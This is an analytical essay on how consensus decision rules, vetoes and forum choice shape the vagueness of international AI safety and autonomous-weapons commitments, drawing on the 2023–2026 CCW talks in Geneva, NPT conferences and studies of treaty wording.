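# How consensus drafting shapes the vagueness of international AI safety commitments

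## How states adopt AI texts, and what makes a text vague

International commitments on AI safety are promises that governments make to one another about how they will build, test, use or restrict AI systems. They appear in treaties, United Nations resolutions, summit declarations and joint statements. Governments adopt most of these texts by consensus, meaning a text passes without a vote if no participating state formally objects. One government can therefore block a text, or threaten to do so until the wording changes, which critics think makes the wording vague.

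In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus, met in Geneva to settle what to do about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of them wanted to "negotiate" a treaty, but the text they adopted has them "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. This wording is vague because to elaborate might mean drafting a treaty or only discussing one, and an instrument need not be a treaty. The consensus rule may have caused the wording, but so may the power of Russia and the United States, which resisted a treaty, since powerful states can weaken a text under other rules too. Separating the two explanations requires knowing what other rules exist and what "vague" means.

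### The rules of adoption

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection", so a state that dislikes a text can join the consensus on it by staying silent. Unanimity is stricter because every state has to declare its agreement, and silence is enough to block a text. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN's disarmament office, describes a 2018 conference on small arms that adopted its outcome document by 98 votes to none. The paper doesn't count this as consensus in the strict sense, because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and the conference had voted on those paragraphs separately.

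Under consensus, any state can veto wording at any stage of the drafting. Drafters put disputed words in square brackets, which stay until every state accepts the words or they are deleted. The GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, opens its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state can reopen a sentence that it accepted months before. States can also block procedure, as Løvold reports Russia did with the agenda on the first day of the November conference. The consensus rule can also hide which states object. Ebo and Prizeman point out that when one delegation objects, others that share its view can stay silent and let it take the blame.

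Under majority voting, no single state can block a text. In the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, the UN Charter requires two-thirds of those present and voting on important questions and a simple majority on the rest. An objector can propose amendments, vote no and ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, but to stop a resolution it needs about half the voters on its side under a simple majority, or more than a third under a two-thirds rule. States use these options often. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted 63 drafts, voted on 49 of them and held 160 votes on single paragraphs.

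Many bodies seek consensus first and allow a vote if it fails. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have such a rule. Once a conference has exhausted all efforts at consensus and a 48-hour pause has passed, its president may call a vote. A two-thirds majority then decides, provided it includes more than half of the states taking part. No review conference has ever adopted a decision this way, and Ebo and Prizeman report a prevailing view among states that a voted outcome would be politically weak. So the 2015 conference ended without a substantive outcome when states split over a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons, and the 2022 conference did too when Russia broke consensus over language on Ukraine. Under the rules, an objector can only delay a decision. But the option of a vote restrains objectors only if they think somebody will call one, so in practice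 an objector at these conferences has something close to a veto.

Finally, some texts apply only to the states that choose to sign them. A state that objects can stay out, or bargain over the wording if the drafters badly want its signature, but it cannot stop the others from going ahead. The text may therefore leave out the states that object to it. All treaties work this way, because adopting a treaty's text and joining the treaty are separate acts. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations, and the treaty binds none of them.

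### Joining a consensus with reservations

A state that is unhappy with a text but unwilling to block it can put its doubts on the record. The mildest way is an explanation of position (or "explanation of vote"), a statement made before or after adoption. In 2013 France and the United Kingdom joined the consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development, then explained that they questioned its reference to a "symbiotic relationship" between the two. A state can go further by dissociating itself from particular paragraphs, which means it lets the text pass but declares that it does not accept them. When a UN working group on cybersecurity adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals.

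In September 2026 Turkey told the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons that it was ready to join consensus on the group's report, and in the same statement it explained how it interpreted the text. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Turkey understood the word "must" in the report as restating duties that each state already had, and references to human control as creating no new legal standard.

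Because states can record reservations of this kind, they probably have less need to fight for softer verbs. But the reservations also make the adopted text a poor guide to what states have accepted. Ebo and Prizeman see a risk of an "à la carte" approach, in which states pick the parts they like. They add that when a state dissociates itself from wording, that wording is less likely to become "agreed language", the stock of phrases that later drafters reuse without renegotiating them.

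### Vague, ambiguous, non-binding, shallow, narrow

People who complain that an international text is vague often mean some other fault. It helps to distinguish five properties, because the adoption rule may affect one without affecting the others.

A commitment is vague when its words do not settle whether a given act complies with it. Article VI of the NPT obliges every party to pursue negotiations "in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", but the wording gives no way to tell when the early date has passed. Supporters of the 2017 ban treaty saw it as a way to press the nuclear-weapon states to honour Article VI, while France replied that the treaty was not an "effective measure". Article VI is still binding, meaning that it creates a legal duty, so a commitment can be both binding and vague.

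A non-binding text can also be precise. In December 2025 the General Assembly, whose resolutions are generally recommendations, decided to convene informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the exchanges were to last three days in June 2026 and be open to all UN member and observer states. Anyone could check whether that happened. Such precision is easier, though, when a text only schedules a meeting and doesn't restrict any state's weapons.

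Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings, so opposing states can sign the same text, each with its own reading. The phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which the chair of the CCW's expert group put into its draft, won broad support in 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan saw such control as something the laws of war already require, while the United States saw it as useful guidance on how to comply with them. The phrase is also vague, because "context-appropriate" leaves open how much control is enough. More detail can fix vagueness, but it helps less with ambiguity because choosing one reading means rejecting some state's position.

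Depth is how far a commitment requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow commitment requires little or no change. Turkey's reading of "must" illustrates this, because a sentence that only restates existing duties adds no new requirement, however strong its verb. Depth is hard to judge from the wording alone, because one has to estimate what states would have done without the text.

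Scope is what a text covers, and a text with a narrow scope can still be clear. The CCW's expert group has a mandate on "lethal" autonomous weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to delete it, arguing that lethality results from how people use a weapon and that the word might leave a loophole for systems that injure people or damage objects.

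### A checklist for precision

Six questions measure how precise a commitment is: who must act, what they must do, above what threshold, by when, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. A text earns one point for each question it answers clearly enough for an outsider to apply the answer to a real case.

The following two sentences about testing AI models are invented examples. Sentence A reads, "From 1 January 2028, each party shall prohibit the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations until its national institute has run the tests in Annex A; the secretariat shall audit each institute every year, and a party that the secretariat finds in breach shall lose its vote until it complies." Sentence B reads, "States should, as appropriate, encourage adequate testing of advanced models where necessary, without prejudice to national approaches."

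| Question | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each party (1) | States (1) |
| What must they do? | Prohibit release until the institute has run the listed tests (1) | "Encourage adequate testing" (0) |
| Above what threshold? | 10^26 operations in training (1) | "Advanced" (0) |
| By when? | From 1 January 2028, before each release (1) | No date (0) |
| Who checks? | The secretariat, every year (1) | Nobody (0) |
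| What follows a breach? | Loss of the party's vote (1) | Nothing (0) |
| Score | 6 | 1 |

Even sentence A leaves room for argument about whether giving a model to a few business customers counts as a release, and whether later training counts towards the 10^26. A high score also doesn't mean that a text is good. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, the threshold will still be precise but will cover the wrong models.

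The score also does not measure legal force or depth. If sentence B used "shall" instead of "should" and appeared in a treaty, it would be binding but still score 1. Sentence A would keep its six points in a nonbinding political declaration, with "will" in place of "shall". If every national institute already ran those tests before every release, sentence A would be precise but, at least on testing, shallow.

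Much of Sentence B's low score comes from softening words, meaning words or phrases that loosen a duty. "Should" turns an obligation into a recommendation. "As appropriate" and "where necessary" attach a condition and usually let each state judge whether it is met; drafts at the November 2026 conference would have allowed new rules on autonomous weapons only "where necessary", and later "where appropriate". "Without prejudice to" protects something from the text's effects, often a state's existing legal position. The expert group's mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), uses a similar phrase. The group was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. A "without prejudice" clause can make a text clearer if it names the right it protects, so a bare count of softening words would mislead.

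### Sorting the AI texts, and why comparing them is hard

Each of these rules applies to some of the main AI texts. Consensus governs the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly can vote when it lacks consensus. It adopted the terms of a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote, but voted that December on autonomous weapons (164 in favour, 6 against, 7 abstaining) and on military AI (167, 5 and 5). The European Union's AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more member states than the EU, drafted its AI convention largely by consensus and then opened it for signature. Opt-in texts include the declarations of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the US-led political declaration on military AI of the same year. The pledges that AI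 companies made at Seoul in 2024 are also opt-in, with firms as the signatories. In a joint statement by the United States and China, each country has a veto.

Comparing these texts' average vagueness scores by decision rule would not isolate the rule's effect, because states choose the forum partly for its rule. In the same statement in which it offered to join consensus, Turkey said that the expert group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument and that the discussions belonged in the CCW "on the basis of consensus". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants the opposite outcome and values the General Assembly as a forum that "abuse of consensus" cannot block. If states that want weak texts steer the talks into consensus bodies, those bodies will produce weak texts even if the rule itself does not weaken them.

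The subject matter can also make a text vague. Ebo and Prizeman attribute the preference for consensus in disarmament to the subject's closeness to national security, where many states think only an outcome everyone accepts will be credible and workable. States may therefore take subjects to consensus bodies because those subjects are hard. The terms of the scientific panel passed without a vote and are quite exact. They set 40 members and two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. But a panel that writes reports does not threaten any state's weapons. The Assembly voted on its resolution on autonomous weapons, but on next steps the text only encourages states to "conduct further exchanges". Bruun and colleagues suggest that states were waiting for the outcome in Geneva.

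States can also move a text to another forum before adopting it. They negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty under a consensus rule until Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 2 April. Classified by adoption rule, the treaty is a voted text, though its drafters had spent the negotiations trying to satisfy every state that might object.

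The most useful evidence therefore comes from comparing texts on the same subject, either successive drafts of one sentence, where it is known who asked for each change, or texts on one topic adopted under two different rules. Even then, three explanations other than the adoption rule could account for how vague a text is. Powerful states may want loose wording and be able to get it under any rule. States may take more care over words that will bind them. The technology may be so uncertain that nobody knows what number to write in place of "advanced".

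## Why a veto tends to produce vague wording

### Five governments and one number

To see the effect of the adoption rule, suppose five governments are negotiating how strictly developers must test new AI models, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 10. They prefer levels 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9. If they fail to agree, the level stays at 0, because none of them wants to burden its own companies alone. Each government accepts any level closer to its preferred one than 0 is. The government that prefers 2 therefore accepts nothing above 4, since 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. The other four would accept anything above 0 and below 10.

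Under consensus the ceiling is 4, and it would still be 4 if the other four governments all wanted 10, or if three more governments that wanted 2 joined the talks. Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious programme, after work that Arild Underdal published in 1980. He wrote that where all significant parties must agree and they consider an issue only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...". Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, reach a similar result with game theory. In their model, each party has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let pass, and the group can adopt nothing more demanding than the lowest limit, however many parties are opposed.

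With a ceiling of 4, the text could land anywhere from 2 to 4, since all five governments prefer 2 to anything lower. Procedure may decide where. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) point out in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that the order of voting can matter. Suppose one draft is at 2 and another is at 3.5. If the draft at 2 is voted on first, the ambitious governments can block it, knowing that the reluctant one will then accept 3.5 over nothing. If the draft at 3.5 is voted on first, the reluctant government can block it and wait for 2.

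The number of governments matters too, but only if a newcomer is less willing than everyone already there. George Tsebelis, another political scientist, uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding veto players can make change harder but never easier. In the example, a sixth government that wants 7 changes nothing, while one that wants 1 lowers the ceiling to 2. A body with 128 members, like the CCW, is more likely to contain such a government than a group of ten.

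Under majority voting the result is 6, provided that anyone can propose amendments. The governments that want 6, 8 and 9 prefer 6 to any lower number, and those that want 2, 5 and 6 prefer it to any higher one, so 6 wins every vote. If the four more ambitious governments go ahead without the objector, the objector stays at 0 and the four can choose any number up to 10. They would probably settle between 5 and 9, because all four prefer 5 to anything lower and 9 to anything higher.

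Europe's rules on car exhaust are a rough parallel. Member governments first negotiated the introduction of catalytic converters under a unanimity rule, and the talks stalled over small cars in the late 1980s. Hovi and Sprinz report that an ambitious agreement became possible once the rule changed to majority voting, although other factors also helped.

### Why drafters prefer a phrase to a low number

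So far the veto has made the text weak but not vague, since the five governments could still write a clear rule at 3.9. For the text to become vague, the drafters need a reason to prefer loose wording to a low number.

Suppose the chair proposes that developers carry out "adequate testing". The objector reads this as 3 and the other four read it as 7. If each government judges the phrase by its own reading, all five sign. The objector likes 3 better than 3.9, because 3 is closer to 2. The governments that want 6, 8 and 9 like 7 better than 3.9. Only the government that wants 5 would rather have the clear text, and it will not block the phrase if the alternative is nothing. (With just two readings the phrase is strictly ambiguous, but a vague one that could mean anything from 3 to 7 works the same way.)

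| Outcome | What the objector does | What the other four do | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus on a clear text just below 4 | Almost 4 | Almost 4 | Almost 4 |
| Consensus on "adequate testing" | 3 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Majority vote for 6, if all comply | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The four sign a text at 6 alone | 0 | 6 | 4.8 |

The clear text would have held the objector to almost 4, whereas under the vague phrase the objector does only 3. But the average is much higher under the phrase, so which wording is better depends on the problem. The phrase is better if total effort matters, as it does with most pollution. If the danger depends on the least careful participant, the clear low number is better. Some of the risks from advanced AI may be of this kind, because one badly tested model can do harm far outside the country that built it.

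The average also assumes that the four keep doing 7 while a competitor does 3. If their companies complain, they may move to the objector's reading. All five would then do 3, which is less than a clear text would have secured.

Drafters facing a veto can also narrow a text and keep its wording clear. This has happened several times at the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where each state with decision rights can block a measure. Van Elteren and Kleshnina report that China and Russia objected in 2022 to a plan to enlarge two protected areas of sea. The United States went back to the original areas and put their upper boundary 20 metres below the surface, and the merged plan passed in 2024. The text became less ambitious but no vaguer. Narrowing a text doesn't always win agreement, though. The backers of a protected area off East Antarctica reduced it from seven zones to three between 2012 and 2015,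 but it was still a draft in 2025.

Negotiators can easily shrink a protected area because it is measured in square kilometres, but it is much harder to offer half of "human control" or "responsible development". This suggests that a veto leads to vagueness mainly where the disputed thing can't be measured in units, or where a low number would embarrass the governments that agreed to it. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War arms control, supports the point about embarrassment. It traces weak, face-saving institutions to a clash between social pressure to create an institution and lasting disagreement about whether it is worth creating. Governments in that position need a result to show at home, and a phrase like "adequate testing" is easier to present than a low number.

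### When the others can go elsewhere

The objector accepts nothing above 4 because it expects 0 if it blocks. The other governments can change that expectation. Suppose the objector believes that if it blocks, they will take the text to another forum and adopt 6. Suppose also that a rule at 6 would affect it anyway, perhaps because its companies sell in their markets. It then expects blocking to lead to 6, which is 4 away from the 2 it wants, so it accepts anything up to 6. If it sees only an even chance that the others will act, the expected distance falls to 3 and it accepts anything up to 5. In general, the highest value it accepts is 4 + 2*p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the others going ahead.

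The threat works only if the outside rule constrains the objector. If it doesn't, the objector can enjoy the safety the others provide without contributing, so it may even welcome their departure. The others must also be able to manage without the objector. Underdal later narrowed his law for this reason, adding that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Hovi and Sprinz note that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force after the United States had repudiated it.

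An objector can also give way while keeping its veto. In the 1980s, European talks on pollution from large power plants required unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least ambitious government involved. The other governments compensated the UK's former allies until the UK was the only one still objecting, and it then conceded.

A threat to leave is less credible when the governments making it would settle for a watered-down text. Van Elteren and Kleshnina model a similar problem as a game in which two states take turns proposing texts, with demands ranging from 0 to 1. If a state blocks a demanding proposal, only empty texts pass from then on as punishment. With their example values, this threat can sustain demands of up to 0.9. But if proposers may offer any text, they would rather offer a modest one than an empty one, so they won't carry out the punishment. Agreement can then continue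 at a demand of 0.5. Ambitious governments in a consensus forum have the same difficulty, because an objector that expects them to accept a weaker text in the end has little reason to worry about their plans for a stronger one. A past departure makes the next threat more credible, which is one reason the Arms Trade Treaty's move to a vote in 2013 matters beyond the arms trade.

### Depth, and why good compliance proves little

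Governments usually comply with the treaties they sign. In the 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this that enforcement mattered little, and that most breaches came from unclear treaties, limited state capacity or economic and social change. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that states choose which treaties to make. They compared these scholars to a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because her district's orchestras, which now rehearse less, make about as few mistakes in concerts as those in a rival district that has not cut rehearsals, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

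They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth. In their tariff example, both sides start with tariffs of 100 percent and each is tempted to cheat. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. A deeper cut needs longer retaliation because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

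For the five governments, the argument implies that near-perfect compliance with a text at 3.9 would be unsurprising and would be little evidence of what a text at 7 could achieve. Vague wording makes compliance records even less informative, because a government that does 3 can report that its testing is adequate. The argument also implies that if nobody will punish a breach, states may avoid deep commitments even without a veto, and an objector may stay at 0 after a majority votes for 6.

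A later debate concerns whether broad membership requires shallower commitments. In the example it does, but only because all five governments must follow the same number. A text could instead set almost 4 for the objector and 7 for the rest, and each government would still prefer its own figure to 0. This would state precisely the different standards that "adequate testing" allows without saying so, and the objector would do slightly more. Such a text is hard to agree on because the lower standard for one government would be in print, and the others would have to defend it.

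### What states do with loose wording

The example assumes that the objector does 3 when it signs a vague text. It is hard to study whether governments act on vague wording, because negotiators usually reserve it for the provisions they disagree about. If states ignore those provisions, the wording may be the cause, or the states may never have intended to act.

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found an agreement that largely avoids this problem. In 1991 fifty people from 35 countries, few of them representing governments, met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions. These are independent bodies that monitor a state's conduct towards its own residents. Four participants drafted a set of principles behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted them on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed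 these Paris Principles in 1993, unchanged and without a vote. States had almost no chance to soften the parts they disliked, so haste and gaps in the drafters' knowledge explain why some provisions are firm and others loose more than bargaining does. For example, the drafters neglected features of Latin American ombudsmen because hardly anyone in the room knew about them.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions in 107 countries had when they were founded. The Principles recommend eight of these safeguards firmly, in precise and unconditional terms, and nine flexibly, in vague, optional or conditional terms. They leave out the other five. The two groups of recommended safeguards were similar to begin with. Institutions founded before the Paris meeting had on average 63 percent of the safeguards later recommended firmly and 64 percent of those later recommended flexibly.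 Experts also rated the two groups about equally hard to implement.

Among institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated probability of having a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they recommended it firmly. Recommending a safeguard flexibly made no detectable difference compared with omitting it. Firm wording had its largest effect in authoritarian states, where the probability was 0.42 for omitted safeguards and 0.81 for firmly recommended ones. In democracies, the corresponding probabilities were 0.60 and 0.73.

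A comparison of institutions created before and after the meeting suggests that flexible wording may have reduced adoption in authoritarian states. There, the probability of having a flexibly recommended safeguard fell from 0.64 in the older institutions to 0.44 in the newer ones, while in democracies it barely changed. Linos and Pegram suspect that authoritarian governments adopted the firmly recommended safeguards to earn credit and did less about the rest. They call this result tentative because it compares different countries.

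An official can cite a loose clause to defend an omission, as a government minister did in Chile. The country's national human rights institution, created in 2009, cannot receive complaints from individuals, although this was a standard power elsewhere in Latin America. The minister pointed out that the power was not essential under the Paris Principles.

If states treat AI commitments the same way, the example overstates what "adequate testing" would achieve, since the objector might do 0 where the model assumes 3. But the study covers only one non-binding human rights text, and only countries that chose to set up an institution. Linos and Pegram also doubt that their result on flexible wording would carry over fully to agreements that states negotiate themselves. Still, the Principles had firm terms even though the Assembly adopted them without a vote. So consensus doesn't soften a text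 unless some government reads the draft closely enough to object.

### Rival explanations

The most direct test of whether a veto tends to produce vague wording would compare the vagueness of many texts adopted under different voting rules. No study published between 2020 and 2026 seems to have done this for UN resolutions or treaties. One obstacle is that existing databases of General Assembly votes leave out resolutions adopted by consensus, which the comparison would need, as Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022) note in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*.

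*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be a suitable measure of vagueness. Raters judge whether a text permits or prohibits each of a set of concrete cases. If a share *x* of the judgments on a case is "permitted", the case scores 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The text's score is the average over all cases. AI models can stand in for the human raters, though their scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.48) on 20 university speech policies.

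Without such a test, the veto is only one of several possible explanations for vague wording, and these explanations overlap. A powerful state objecting in a consensus forum, for example, fits several of them. The table shows where they differ.

| Explanation | Where it predicts vague wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The veto | Wording loosens between drafts when a state objects, whatever its size | Equally vague texts where no single state could block |
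| Powerful states' preferences | Wording loosens when a major power objects, under any rule | Small states win the same concessions |
| Precision traded for binding force | Binding texts are vaguer than non-binding ones on the same subject | Non-binding texts are just as vague |
| Uncertain technology | Thresholds and test methods are vague, while dates and inspectors are precise | Dates, inspectors and penalties are vague too |
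| Choice of forum | Wording is loose from the first mandate or draft | Wording starts firm and loosens only after an objection |

Unequal power is the most serious rival explanation for vague wording, because a consensus rule can hide it. Richard Steinberg's work on world trade talks, which van Elteren and Kleshnina cite, describes how members' formally equal right to object hid the greater bargaining power of the largest. If the same is true of AI talks, who objects matters more than the adoption rule, and the United States, China or Russia could also get vague wording under majority voting, because the majority needs them. The most revealing cases would be those in which a small state blocks alone in a consensus body or a major power loses a vote.

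The trade between precision and binding force plausibly assumes that governments take more care over words that could later come before a court. But according to Linos and Pegram, when an agreement asks for a big change in behaviour, states often weaken its form by making it non-binding, loosely worded and free of monitoring all at once. In that case, non-binding texts on difficult subjects would be vague too.

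Uncertainty about the technology can explain why a text lacks a threshold, but it is hard to see why it would stop governments from naming a deadline or an inspector. If a text scores 0 on every question in the precision checklist, uncertainty probably isn't the only reason. Uncertainty should also affect national laws and company policies, over which no foreign government holds a veto.

Governments that already want a weak text may choose a forum that requires consensus, in which case the text would have been weak wherever they wrote it. Successive drafts help to separate this explanation from the effect of the veto. If a state objects to a firm sentence midway through the talks, its choice of forum had not secured everything it wanted.

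### The case for leaving it vague

Diplomats often defend vague wording as "constructive ambiguity", which is a serious argument. Enemies who could not agree on a number can still sign a vague phrase and keep meeting. Later practice, expert guidance and court rulings can then give the phrase a more precise meaning than anyone could have negotiated at the start. In a 2000 comparison of hard and soft law in international relations, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that softer arrangements are easier to reach, cope better with uncertainty and require governments to give up less sovereignty. A loose standard may also stay useful for longer than an exact one because AI changes so fast.

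Climate negotiators have become skilled at such wording. Bellinger (2016), in *Climate Change Agreements*, describes a paper by Sue Biniaz, long the US State Department's top environmental lawyer, that lists punctuation and thirty other ways of settling differences in the climate talks. Loose terms can also bring in more countries. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created human rights institutions sooner if the firm parts of the Paris Principles had been more flexible.

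It is less certain that ambiguity wins people over. Dong and colleagues applied their measure to online public discussions in Taiwan and Austria and found no sign that more ambiguous statements drew wider support across opposing groups. In data from a British experiment, where groups of citizens rated statements meant to express common ground, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, while the share who disagreed changed little. These findings count against the idea that vague words turn opponents into supporters. Ambiguity could still help in negotiations between governments, which hold vetoes that citizens in a discussion lack, because a diplomat may accept a phrase without liking it.

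Continued talks can also leave the central disagreement unresolved. *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021) examines deliberate imprecision in UN Security Council resolutions on the use of force, and Resolution 1441 on Iraq is a central case. All fifteen members voted for it in November 2002. It threatened Iraq with "serious consequences" but did not settle whether an attack would need another Council decision. In March 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom invaded, arguing that they already had the authority, while France and Russia maintained that they did not.

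The veto also makes it hard to give vague wording a stricter meaning later. Once "adequate testing" is in force, the objector does 3, which is only 1 away from what it wants. If the others now propose to define the phrase as 3.9, the objector blocks the definition, although it would have accepted a clear 3.9 before there was any agreement. It now accepts nothing above 3, because the vague text already gives it most of what it wanted and it has no reason to concede more. The ambitious governments can likewise block any attempt to loosen the text, a protective effect of unanimity that Hovi and Sprinz stress. To get above 3, the others would need a change in the objector's preferences, a vote or a credible threat to go elsewhere.

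Records from Antarctica are somewhat more encouraging. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals made to the Antarctic Treaty meetings since 1991. The meetings immediately adopted 80 percent of those that revised an existing arrangement and 38 percent of those that would have created a new one. Allowing for differences in period, subject and procedure reduces the gap from 42 percentage points to 28. So an existing agreement is easier to amend than a new one is to create, even when every party has a veto. However, many of these revisions were scheduled updates of management plans, and the figures do not show whether they made the rules stricter. In 2025 the meeting adopted a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony that China had co-proposed, while China continued to oppose special protection for the species.

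## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2023–2026

The Antarctic figures only count how many proposals passed, but the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons make it possible to follow changes in wording, because several drafts of the same sentences exist and some delegations explained publicly what they could not accept. In less than a year, a draft set of rules lost several clauses, and a plan to negotiate a treaty became a plan to "elaborate" an "instrument". Only some of the changes made the text vaguer. Drafters also deleted some clauses entirely and made at least one more precise.

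### The mandate and the rolling text

In 2023 the parties to the CCW told their expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and to take into account the "example of existing Protocols within the Convention", in a decision that Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces. Governments that wanted a treaty could point to those protocols, which are binding treaties on particular weapons, while governments that opposed one could cite the phrase "without prejudging its nature" or argue that a list of elements is not yet a draft. The mandate was therefore ambiguous before the drafting began, which fits the idea that governments settle for a weak text when they choose the forum. But the parties had adopted the mandate by consensus too, so a veto may already have shaped it.

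The group met for ten days in each of the next three years. In 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed working from a "rolling text", a single draft he would keep revising. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he explained that he had built it from the proposals and positions that states brought to the group's first session. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) describes a text divided into "boxes", each on a different element of a possible agreement. Delegations commented and sent in their own wording, and the chair issued new versions.

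This method lets a clause survive for years even if some governments dislike it, because nobody has yet agreed to anything. On the last day, however, all 128 parties must accept every clause. Objectors can wait until then, so the draft may look more widely accepted than it is. Support for the draft grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

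### What the September report lost and gained

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS text had five sections, on the definition of the weapons, applicable law, prohibitions and human control, precautions before deployment, and accountability. The chair circulated a draft report based on it on 7 July 2026 and a revised draft on 3 September, according to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted the final report on the night of 4–5 September. The chair had asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice for finishing after a deadline, and he dates the adoption 4 September.

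The right-hand column of the table relies on three accounts of the adopted report, by Human Rights Watch, the chair and Turkey. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and Turkey opposes one.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | A system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention | Kept, with a new distinction about who chooses the target |
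| Use of weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war | Prohibited | Still restricted |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| The law that human control must uphold | International law, "in particular" the laws of war | Disputed (see below) |
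| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
| Design and development | States "must" take the rules into account in both | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Absent, after appearing in the July draft |
| Legal review of new weapons | "Should" | Apparently "must" |

The definition, which the group calls a "characterization", is the clearest gain. The December wording did not settle whether a weapon counts as autonomous when a person picks the target and the weapon only has to find it. Under the final wording, the answer depends on whether people have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. A few hours before adoption, the chair explained that a particular formation singled out by the people planning an attack is a "specific group of targets", but that if they have only named a category and the system decides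 which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. On this reading, a missile fired at one identified ship would probably fall outside the definition, while a drone sent to destroy any radar it finds would fall inside.

The chair also recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. Such a test would have let a government exclude a weapon by describing its purpose differently. Russia and the United States joined the consensus on the report, so the group agreed on a fairly exact definition even though any state could have blocked it. But the definition does not restrict anyone by itself, and it can still be changed.

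The chair cut the paragraph on manufacturing because the group could not agree on whether to use "shall" or "should". He explained the decision on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). (Speech-recognition software produces these unofficial transcripts, which contain errors such as "power 34" for "para 34", so quotations from them may be slightly inaccurate.) Some delegations could not accept "shall", because it implies a treaty. The chair thought "should" would be worse than nothing, since it might weaken duties that states already had. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the loss.

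In the example of the five governments, a vague text was always at least as good as no text for the governments that wanted strict rules. The example leaves out the case shown by the deleted paragraph, where some law already exists. A soft verb can then suggest that an existing duty was always optional, so drafters may prefer to say nothing about it.

The change to the applicable law is harder to assess. On 1 September the draft still referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). Human Rights Watch welcomed this phrase in its statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), because it also covered human rights law. After the report was adopted, the organisation reported that the text had narrowed to humanitarian law alone. But the chair, presenting the adopted report a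 week later, described human control as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". According to a United Nations transcript, Panama had argued during the session that humanitarian law is not the only branch of law that applies in armed conflict. If the chair's phrase matches the report, the plainly broad wording of the draft was replaced with ambiguous wording, which Panama can interpret as including human rights law and other governments can interpret as excluding it.

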